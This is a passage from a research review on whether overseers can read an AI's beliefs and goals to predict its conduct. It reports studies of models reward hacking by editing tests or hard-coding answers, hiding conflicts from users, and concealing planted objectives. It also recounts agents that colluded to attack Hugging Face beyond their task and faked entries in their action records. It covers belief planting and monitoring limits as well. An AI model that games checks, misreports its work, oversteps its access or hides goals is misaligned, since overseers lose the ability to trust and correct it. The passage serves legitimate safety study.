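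The 95% figure exaggerates how badly the models play because it counts any gain, however small, but Sobotka and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they look only at each model's most likely action. The figure also includes mistakes that have little to do with beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs are drawn at random, about half of such games have one action that scores more whatever the opponent does, and a model that misses it has failed to use the payoff table. Some of the mistakes came from a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but gave B much less when B was best. This bias toward A remained when B was listed first. Overseers who knew such a model's beliefs about its opponent, and knew it was trying to score points, would still mispredict its play unless they also knew about this bias.

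### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The main objection to these experiments is that a probe shows what researchers can decode from a model's activations, which may not be what the model believes or uses. Researchers train the probe on the right answers, so it may pick up information that the model does not use when it chooses. The probe might even compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. In either case, the model would not be acting against its beliefs, because the researchers would have misidentified them.

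The experiments support the critics' claim about conduct if models really fail to act on their beliefs. But if the probes detect something other than the beliefs the models act on, the experiments mainly show that overseers do not yet have access to those beliefs.

An obvious test is to change the activations and see whether the action changes. Sobotka and colleagues pushed them in the direction that their probe associated with a different kind of opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they would make against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a poker game, gpt-oss-20b's result was close to chance. Okcu and colleagues edited activations that predicted fairly well how near the model was to a decision. Pushing these towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a push of the same size in a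 random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning with those from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues say that their probes show only what information can be decoded, and that their failed edits do not prove that the model doesn't use it, since other edits might have worked.

Sobotka and colleagues defend their probes more firmly. To check that the probes were not computing the answers themselves, they trained an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. It did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium strategies or the opponent's type. The probes did well above chance on both, so the models must have done some of the computation. But the predictor nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, the belief on which the payoff comparison depends, because that strategy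 is close to a count of past moves.

They also argue that the model can easily access whatever their linear probes find. A linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations, and every component of the network that reads those activations also begins with a weighted sum. The information is still readable in the layers where the choice forms, so the model has not discarded it by then. They add that if the model acts on a richer representation that doesn't incorporate this accurate estimate, that is just one way for a belief-action gap to arise.

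This last reply works because they define an internal belief as an accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model uses it. The definition suits someone who wants to make models play better, since it helps them find knowledge the model isn't using. It is less useful to an overseer trying to predict what a model will do, who needs to know which information the model will use.

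Their best evidence comes from asking the models directly, without probes, what the opponent was likely to do. The best reply to the models' stated answers also did better than the models' own play. Together with Gemma's calculations, this makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the probes.

An overseer cannot assume in advance that either probes or a model's own answers will be the more accurate guide to its beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in the party game The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method of reading activations. But when Okcu and colleagues compared probes with a model's answers about neighbouring walls at 15 maze positions, the answers were right every time, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the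 direction.

### Do reasoning and better models close the gap?

R fell when gpt-oss-20b had time to reason, but it isn't clear that this was because the model corrected its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they found a sentence that announced the choice, and in nearly all of these the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

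In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers also asked the model about its surroundings at each point. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In 161 of the 682 changes, the model switched from a good move to a worse one, and in 66 of those 161, all its answers stayed correct. The questions covered only neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so the model's beliefs about something else, such as the best route, could have changed.

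Editing the model's reasoning often changed its move. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the unfinished reasoning stating that the model's second choice was correct. If the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7 at that point, it always switched to the suggested one, and even at 0.95 or above it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the chain of thought influences the choice. But the added sentence told the model which move to make without giving it new information about the maze, so the result doesn't show that beliefs about the maze govern the move.

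Knowing those beliefs helped the researchers slightly in predicting mistakes. They tried to forecast when the model was about to abandon a good move, and scored the forecasts on a scale where random ranking gets 0.066 and perfect ranking gets 1. Forecasts based on the model's behaviour alone scored 0.273. Adding its answers about the surroundings raised the score to 0.334.

Training can also improve play. Schmied and colleagues trained two smaller Gemma2 models on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for earning more in the bandit task. Afterwards, both models' results were closer to those of the best possible play. The smallest model tried more of the buttons, though it still explored too little.

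The gap between belief and action may be smaller in more capable models. Sobotka and colleagues could not probe closed models, so they asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do. The best reply to its stated belief would have earned more than its actual play in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, and in 28.1% with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason before answering, showed little of the bias towards particular letters.

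Part of the gap between what models believe and what they do looks like a weakness that developers will remove as they make models more useful. An AI without that weakness would follow the expected-utility rule more closely, and overseers who also knew its goals could more easily predict its actions from its beliefs.

### Planting a belief

The best evidence that a model's beliefs drive its behaviour comes from researchers who plant a belief and then look for changes in behaviour. They usually plant the belief through synthetic document finetuning. They choose a claim, often a false one, and have a language model write many documents from a fictional world in which the claim is true. They then train another model on these documents and test whether it has come to believe the claim.

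Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a demanding standard for successfully planting a fact in a model. The model should use the fact in tasks several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates, and keep to it when challenged or asked to check its own answer. Probes should also show that the model represents the fact in much the same way as things it really knows. Planted facts often met this standard, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and probes showed that the model represented them differently. According to an appendix, success depended mostly on whether the documents agreed with one another and directly reinforced the claim, and little on how credible their sources seemed.

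Telling a model the false fact in its prompt, or editing the network's internals directly, did not plant beliefs this deep. So another possible reason that editing activations had weak effects in the games and the maze is that pushing activations in one direction is a poor way to change a belief. If so, the small change in behaviour is weak evidence of how much the belief matters.

A model that uses a planted fact in an estimate is still only answering questions. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, comes closer to testing what models do. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked, as the hard-coding agent does. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The models then reward hacked more or less than before,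 depending on the documents. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, describe the results as preliminary.

These effects probably weaken on topics further from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political leanings shifted most on direct political questions and less on questions less similar in meaning, though the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias.

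It is also hard to confirm that the training planted a belief at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check a planted belief with the same methods as any other belief, so planting one does not solve the measurement problem. The model might be playing along with the fictional world, or it might hold the belief only in some contexts. If researchers count a model as believing a claim only when it consistently behaves as if the claim were true, they can't use that behaviour as evidence that beliefs drive action.

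The documents may also change what a model values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's account of how its model should behave, before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values because their documents had discussed different specifications. The documents in the reward-hacking experiment could also have changed the model's values. A model that reads about Claude's habits might come to expect reward hacking of itself, or it might come to care more about its score, and we could not tell which had happened from its behaviour on the tasks.

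## Do models do things they know their users do not want?

The models in the maze and the button game failed at tasks they were trying to do well. Incompetence is a poor explanation when a model knows what its user wants, says so if asked, and skilfully does something else. Most of the evidence that models do this concerns reward hacking.

### Cheating and disavowing it

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. The report describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, cheated on programming tasks. One task asked for a very fast program and compared its output with a correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated. The program that o3 wrote searched the running process for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a step needed to measure its real running time, so it appeared to finish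 almost instantly.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR says o3 seemed equally aware of its cheating on many other tasks, though on some it reliably answered that its conduct was what the user intended. METR gives no overall rate across tasks.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, where o3 could read the whole scoring function. On one of the research tasks it cheated in all 21 runs. METR tried adding various instructions to that task and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat:

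| Added instruction | Plans to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 14 |

With 20 attempts each, differences of this size could easily be chance. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.)

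METR suggests that o3 may have cheated because it treated the tasks as a game in which finding unconventional solutions was part of the challenge. Asking o3 whether its plan fit the user's intention may also have prompted it to say no, since the question implies that something is wrong. METR does not report asking the same question after honest solutions, which would have been the obvious check. Still, o3 reliably said yes after cheating on some tasks, so the question did not always lead it to say no. Those tasks also suggest that o3 was sometimes mistaken about what the user wanted.

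In METR's tests, o3's output and chain of thought described its methods of cheating, which made the cheating easier to catch. METR built a classifier to look for such descriptions, and OpenAI ran it on past queries to o3. METR confirmed by hand that the flagged chains of thought discussed cheating.

The behaviour has continued in newer models. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR could not say how capable the model was. METR tries to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. According to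 R&D World, OpenAI's own system card acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Other companies' models also behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some of which did not involve coding, and found that all of them exploited flaws in their instructions, Grok 4 most often.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

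### One faulty test, seven models

An ideal experiment on how much conduct depends on something other than information would give several agents the same information and vary only what they want. Nobody can do this exactly, but Ozer and Nti (2026) come fairly close in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave seven models the same 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a program that recognises palindromes had to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". In the prompt, Ozer and Nti told the model to follow the specification, said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. They counted it as cheating if the model edited the tests anyway or wrote code that passed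 the faulty one.

| Model | Cheated, out of 120 episodes | Cheated and clearly explained the conflict to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The models that cheated had noticed the problem, just as the others had. The two Claude models told the user about the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. Two AI judges read the models' reasoning in the 467 episodes with cheating and agreed that the model had recognised the conflict in 454. In 161, the model called its approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating. Gemini always cheated and Claude never did, but an overseer who could see only whether a model had noticed the conflict would have got nearly the same answer for both.

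But the models differ in much more than motive. Different companies trained them on different data, their abilities vary, and they may have interpreted the same instructions differently. A model can also recognise that a test contradicts the specification without believing that the user would rather see the test fail.

Comparisons within one model avoid some of these problems. When the prompt added a history of failure and criticism, cheating by DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 68% to 86%, although the specification and tests stayed the same. Ozer and Nti had not planned to analyze this change separately. Their planned analysis combined the added history with a threat of shutdown, which had no effect, and the combined result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

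In half of the episodes, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without this note and in 26 of 60 with it. Qwen considered whether it might be caught in 62% of its cheating episodes with the note and 17% without it, but it cheated about as often either way. DeepSeek reacted similarly. The note evidently affected what Qwen and DeepSeek thought about, but an overseer could not have inferred from those thoughts that the models were about to cheat less.

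The models' stated principles were no better a guide to what they would do. In another part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, and it usually gave moral reasons when asked to imagine having human impulses. This supports the suspicion that a model disavows cheating partly because that is how it answers that kind of question. The reasoning in the programming tasks is better evidence of what the models believed, because nobody had asked them whether their approach was acceptable.

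### Did the models misjudge what the user wanted?

Ozer and Nti originally told the models to do two incompatible things and did not say which mattered more. They later added that the specification took priority and that the model should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 episodes with this instruction. Without it, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of their comparable episodes.

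A natural explanation is that those five models had simply guessed wrong about what the user wanted. If so, access to their beliefs would have been very useful, because the user could have found and corrected the wrong guess without changing the models' goals.

However, the added instruction also made reporting a conflict an acceptable outcome, which may have changed what the models stood to gain. The coding agent described earlier values passing the tests at w and a correct program at 1 − w. In the original task, it gets w for writing code to satisfy the faulty test and 1 − w for following the specification, so it cheats if w is above 0.5. But if it values passing the tests only because its work will then be accepted, the new instruction changes the result. The honest solution is now acceptable too, so it gets the full value of 1, which is better than cheating for every w below 1. An agent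 that cared almost entirely about acceptance would behave just as well as one that cared about the specification, so the disappearance of cheating fits either explanation.

Gemini's conduct is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. In 98 of its 120 episodes, Gemini recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, but in its report it either left this out or presented the code as following the specification. If it had thought the user would be happy with code written to fit a faulty test, it would have had little reason to hide what it had done.

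A better experiment would forbid the shortcut and leave the model with a lower score if it obeyed. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. In it, seven AI agents built predictive models from tables of data and tried to improve their scores on a public test set. In one task, each row was labelled with its source, such as a particular user or device, and each source had its own fixed shift in results. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could raise its public score by looking up a source's earlier results, but this was useless for data from new sources. An agent that fitted the real pattern instead would get a lower public score.

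AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against this kind of shortcut. The rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated somewhat more when warned. Most of the agents knew about the shortcut. For six of the seven, another judge found that the agent had named it or questioned the method in at least 88% of the hacked runs.

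Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. The agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it, so making them state their beliefs about validity before submitting their work did not measurably reduce cheating.

In these experiments, telling a model what the user wants worked well when obeying still led to an acceptable outcome and badly when obeying lowered the score. We would expect this from agents that care about the score. But the experiments used different models and tasks. Ozer and Nti also told the models exactly how to handle the conflict, whereas the BaitBench agents had to work out whether a particular technique broke a more general rule, and some may have thought it did not. DeepSeek often described the shortcut as a successful strategy, which suggests that it knew it was using a shortcut but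 did not believe this was wrong.

The results also don't show that each model has a fixed tendency to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate in BaitBench, at 76.1%, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on Ozer and Nti's tasks. Some cheating may depend more on a temporary state than on a lasting goal. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none of which mentioned cheating, to find a pattern in models' activations that corresponds to a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger over the steps before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made a Qwen model cheat less, but weakening it further made the model read failing tests as passing. So this method of reducing the pressure to cheat can also make the beliefs that overseers rely on less accurate. The pattern is also an unreliable warning sign, because in gpt-oss-20b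 it did not distinguish cheating from honest failure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious case, in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

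Each agent in the test had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software, which turned out to be impossible for many of the targets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had AI models analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the models classified 97 as wanting information about the test's scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60 agents, while roughly another 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

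Some agents gave up what chance they had of passing their own tests to run experiments for the others, so a wish to pass does not explain everything the agents did. These agents' reasoning mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective".

The agents also misunderstood the test. They had already found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had not included such a check. Overseers who could read this belief would have understood why the agents were so interested in the scorer, and might have prevented the attack by correcting the belief. The agents would then probably have submitted their illegitimate answers. That would have been far less harmful, but they would have been just as willing to cheat.

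In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often said, correctly, that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. This reasoning rarely changed what the agents did. One agent decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

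Nobody had asked these agents whether they approved of the attack, so a leading question cannot explain what they wrote. More plausibly, they were confused about whose wishes counted. They may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to work together. But confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents still described the attack as outside their task.

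The transcripts behind these findings were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They found it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries in the record of an agent's actions, but the agents made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could learn a good deal about the agents' goals afterwards. That reasoning could in principle have served as a warning during the attack, but it did not stop the attack, which continued until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

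### Rewarding confession

OpenAI has also tried to train models to be open about their misconduct, with a method it calls confessions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the method: the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. Training rewards honesty in the confession, regardless of how well the model did the task. The confessions left out little of the models' misbehaviour.

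If a model lost its task reward by confessing, it would have a reason not to confess, so it makes sense to reward the task and the confession separately. But the model can then cheat, admit it, and keep the reward it got by cheating, so the reward for confession gives it no direct reason to stop.

In Ozer and Nti's tasks, Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen, but it disclosed the conflict at least partly in all 83 of its cheating episodes. These disclosures help the user, who can then reject the code and fix the faulty test. Gemini's users would usually have learned only that all the tests passed.

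A model can honestly confess only to what it believes it did wrong. On the tasks where o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user intended, an honest confession could have left the cheating out.

*Split Personality Training* proposes a method that separates honesty from conduct more thoroughly than confession training does. Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could also affect how well the model does that work. The proposed method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model produces its main answer. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the model's behaviour. Overseers would get a more honest account of the same conduct, and that conduct would improve only if they acted on the account.

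## Could an honest AI simply be asked what its goals are?

Confession training has a model report what it has just done. Overseers could also ask the model what its goal is. An AI's goal, which the critics treat as separate from its beliefs, is also a fact about the world, because the AI is part of the world and its goal affects what happens next. An AI that understands itself should therefore have beliefs about its goal, just as it has beliefs about diamonds and cameras, and an honest AI would report them. Overseers of the coding agent could then ask it for w instead of inferring w from its choices.

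### The case for asking

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) discuss this idea in an appendix to *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards against AI falsehoods. They consider an AI that knows it has acquired goals its principal (the person it works for) does not share, and that behaves well only until it can seize power. They suggest asking it whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly do something that the principal would disapprove of, given the relevant facts. The AI should know that the answer is yes, since it behaves well now only in order to reach such a situation. Answering no would be an unusually clear violation of truthfulness.

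Asking an AI what it might do doesn't require it to put its goal into words, or its overseers to understand that goal. It works even if honesty hasn't improved the AI's motives. Evans and colleagues imagine a truthful AI that maximises its principal's bank balance and might steal from other people's accounts to increase it. If the principal asked first, the AI could not truthfully deny that it might steal.

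An honest AI could refuse to answer, because truthfulness only rules out saying false things. Evans and colleagues would therefore want the stronger guarantee that the system shares everything relevant it knows. They also warn that an AI may have many interacting parts and only imperfect insight into them. Making it truthful about itself might take a similar amount of progress in transparency, because people would need some way to check its answers.

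### What an honest answer depends on

Asking an honest AI about its goal works only if the AI represents the goal in a form it can use to answer, its belief about the goal is true, and the question identifies that goal.

The second condition matters because honesty, as Friedl and colleagues define it, only requires the agent to give its best guess at w, even if that guess is wrong. An agent that knew itself only from its record of choices would have no better evidence of its goals than an outside observer, and many goals fit the same choices. To identify its own goals, it would need more direct access to itself.

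The first condition fails if there is no stored goal to report. The coding agent may have only a collection of habits, such as hard-coding when it sees a test file. Together they could make it act as if w were 0.8, though nothing in the network stores that number or an equivalent. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that many tendencies of language models are like this. A model works out its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so it might learn to report what the answer would be. But how often it gives in to pushback across thousands of conversations depends on its weights as a whole, and the paper suggests that no single pass through the network represents that frequency.

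An AI can also sincerely report a goal it does not have. Suppose the agent's w is 0.8, but it has learned about itself mainly from writing that describes AI assistants as wanting code that works. It believes its w is about 0.2 and says so. This answer is honest, so a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Models can make a similar mistake about their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they pick words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that, when asked to write a "crazy" sentence, generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting. It seems to judge from the sentence, as any other reader could. People make such mistakes too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused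 those choices.

Training could encourage this kind of error. Evans and colleagues point out that if an AI has to be honest but is rewarded for saying something false, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion. An AI that lost reward whenever it admitted to a bad goal might keep the goal but come to believe it had no such goal.

The third condition fails when an honest answer does not reveal the goal. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) had GPT-4.1 book flights for conference visitors, with secret instructions to book only American Airlines even though it cost far more. Across this and three other tasks, asking whether the model's responses were harmful exposed hidden objectives less well than asking about hidden objectives directly. The researchers think this was partly because some objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful.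 A model that booked overpriced flights, for example, could honestly deny doing harm.

Christiano and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by asking only about the outside world. Overseers who learn that a plan involves tampering can reject it without knowing how the tampering works or anything more about the AI's mental state. Questions about what an AI is "trying" to do are much harder to make precise, because people would first have to agree on what counts as trying.

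Training an AI to report its goals honestly is also harder, because researchers can label simple burglaries correctly but have no correct labels for an AI's goal unless they gave it that goal themselves.

### How well do models know themselves?

If a model knows itself better than outsiders can, it has what philosophers call privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, an early experiment that seemed to show this, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own responses, such as whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number or would favour gaining wealth. They trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new datasets, Llama's accuracy in predicting its own responses was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. But models did badly at predicting longer outputs such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks.

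Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may simply have worked out its response internally and read off the requested property. The model would then have real access to itself, but overseers would learn only how it responds to a prompt they already have in mind.

Later experiments tested what models report about traits closer to goals. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. Jack Lindsey writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they were inclined to choose between two lotteries. Lindsey also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately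 without observing their own choices.

This is close to the experiment proposed in the reply, since each weight is a number like w. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from general writing about AI assistants. But they may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. Either might be good enough for overseers, but stored knowledge could go out of date if later training changed the weights.

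A model's self-descriptions can also reflect traits it acquired as a side effect of training. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad material makes a model harmful in general. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models described themselves as more harmful, and that their self-descriptions moved back towards normal after researchers realigned them. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code. However, a model that has become inclined to say sinister things might also say them about itself, so its description could be accurate without any self-knowledge.

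The strongest evidence against self-knowledge comes from Blandfort and Pawar. They used nine behavioural evaluations to measure how models' behaviour varied across situations, then asked the models to predict that variation. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject. The table gives the average correlations between the models' predictions and their behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

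| Information given | Whose behaviour the question was about | Correlation with the model's actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Its own | 0.04 |
| Its own record in other situations | Its own | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions | Its own | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |

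The models apparently described themselves by applying a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" instead of a generic agent mainly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than smaller models did, although the uncertainty was large enough to hide a small improvement. In some evaluations the models differed a good deal from one another, so each had tendencies of its own to know about.

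These results need not contradict Betley's or Plunkett's. Their models had recently been trained to have one strong trait, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about ordinary tendencies that models had acquired in normal training. Estimating a rate is also harder than naming a preference. Finally, Blandfort and Pawar could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting, so some of the wrong answers may not have come from a lack of self-knowledge.

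Other researchers have tested whether models can observe their internal states. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into Claude models' activations, and the models could sometimes detect that something had changed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a similar test on four open-weight models and added a condition in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards the concept without anyone directly altering its activations. The models often reported the prompt as tampering, even when told to distinguish the two, so they may only have been detecting something unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect an inserted concept without identifying it.

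*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives better evidence that a model can access its own internal state. It changes the model's activations while keeping the text the same, so the model's reports of a change do depend on its internal state. It also identifies internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. But a report that something is odd would not help overseers much in learning an AI's goal, because they need to know what the internal state is.

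### Finding goals that researchers planted

Researchers who train a goal into a model know roughly what an honest answer would be. The best-known example is a model that Marks and colleagues built from Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it developed a general tendency to please reward models, which they also trained it to hide. When asked whether it had hidden objectives, it said its main goal was to be helpful.

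*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compares such techniques on five test cases, including this model. In each case, a Claude model said things that it apparently knew to be false. The researchers did not give their methods examples of correct answers from the test cases, because overseers would not have such examples when it mattered. On average, the models initially answered honestly 27% of the time. Training them on general examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

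The researchers also tried to detect lies. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking a model to judge its own statements scored 0.82, and the best method, which added honesty training, scored 0.88. Probes and changes to activations did worse than asking the model.

The model with the hidden goal improved least. Its honesty rate was 36% with honesty training and 10% with prompting. In three of the other cases, including one in which the model had to reveal an encrypted instruction, the best method brought the rate close to or above 80%. Some of the confessions were detailed, such as one in which the model admitted to recommending chocolate regardless of the recipe, encouraging people to vote, and giving unnecessary population figures.

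Wang and colleagues are unsure how well this model understands its own goal, so they don't know the highest score it could achieve. If it fully understands the goal, most of its answers after honesty training were still lies, but otherwise some of its denials may have been sincere. An overseer would need to know which is true, because more honesty training would help only in the first case.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each model describe its own behaviour. They added the adapter to a version of the reward-pleasing model built on Llama 3.3 70B and asked it 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. But its answers never mentioned the goal behind all of them, which was to score well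 with reward models. A good investigator might guess that goal from the 16 reported biases, but only by inference, as with any other evidence about conduct.

Narrower behaviours are easier to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. These models often admitted their behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI write varied openings for the model to continue. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their adapter and 53% with the next-best method, but the original 58.0% suggests that the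 adapter's advantage may be smaller.

These scores are harder to interpret because not every planted behaviour takes hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen model, and only 7 showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass, so a denial from one of the other six might be partly true.

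*Spilling the Beans* reports the highest success rate. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, in half of which it admitted a factual mistake. It then admitted secret objectives far more often in long, unrelated tasks, despite instructions to conceal them. On a scale where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms, direct questioning scored 0 before the training and 0.98 after. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the objectives were written in the model's prompt, so it only had to repeat what it had read. This is good evidence that training in candour carries over to new subjects, but it does not test whether a model can identify a goal it learned in training.

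### Would this work for goals that nobody planted?

When researchers have planted a narrow goal in an AI, questioning and related methods reveal much about the goal that knowing the AI's beliefs would not. The critics therefore go too far if they mean that honest answers reveal nothing about goals. But even in these favourable conditions, investigators with ten guesses failed to identify the behaviour about two times in five, and the model with a broader goal usually did not admit to having it.

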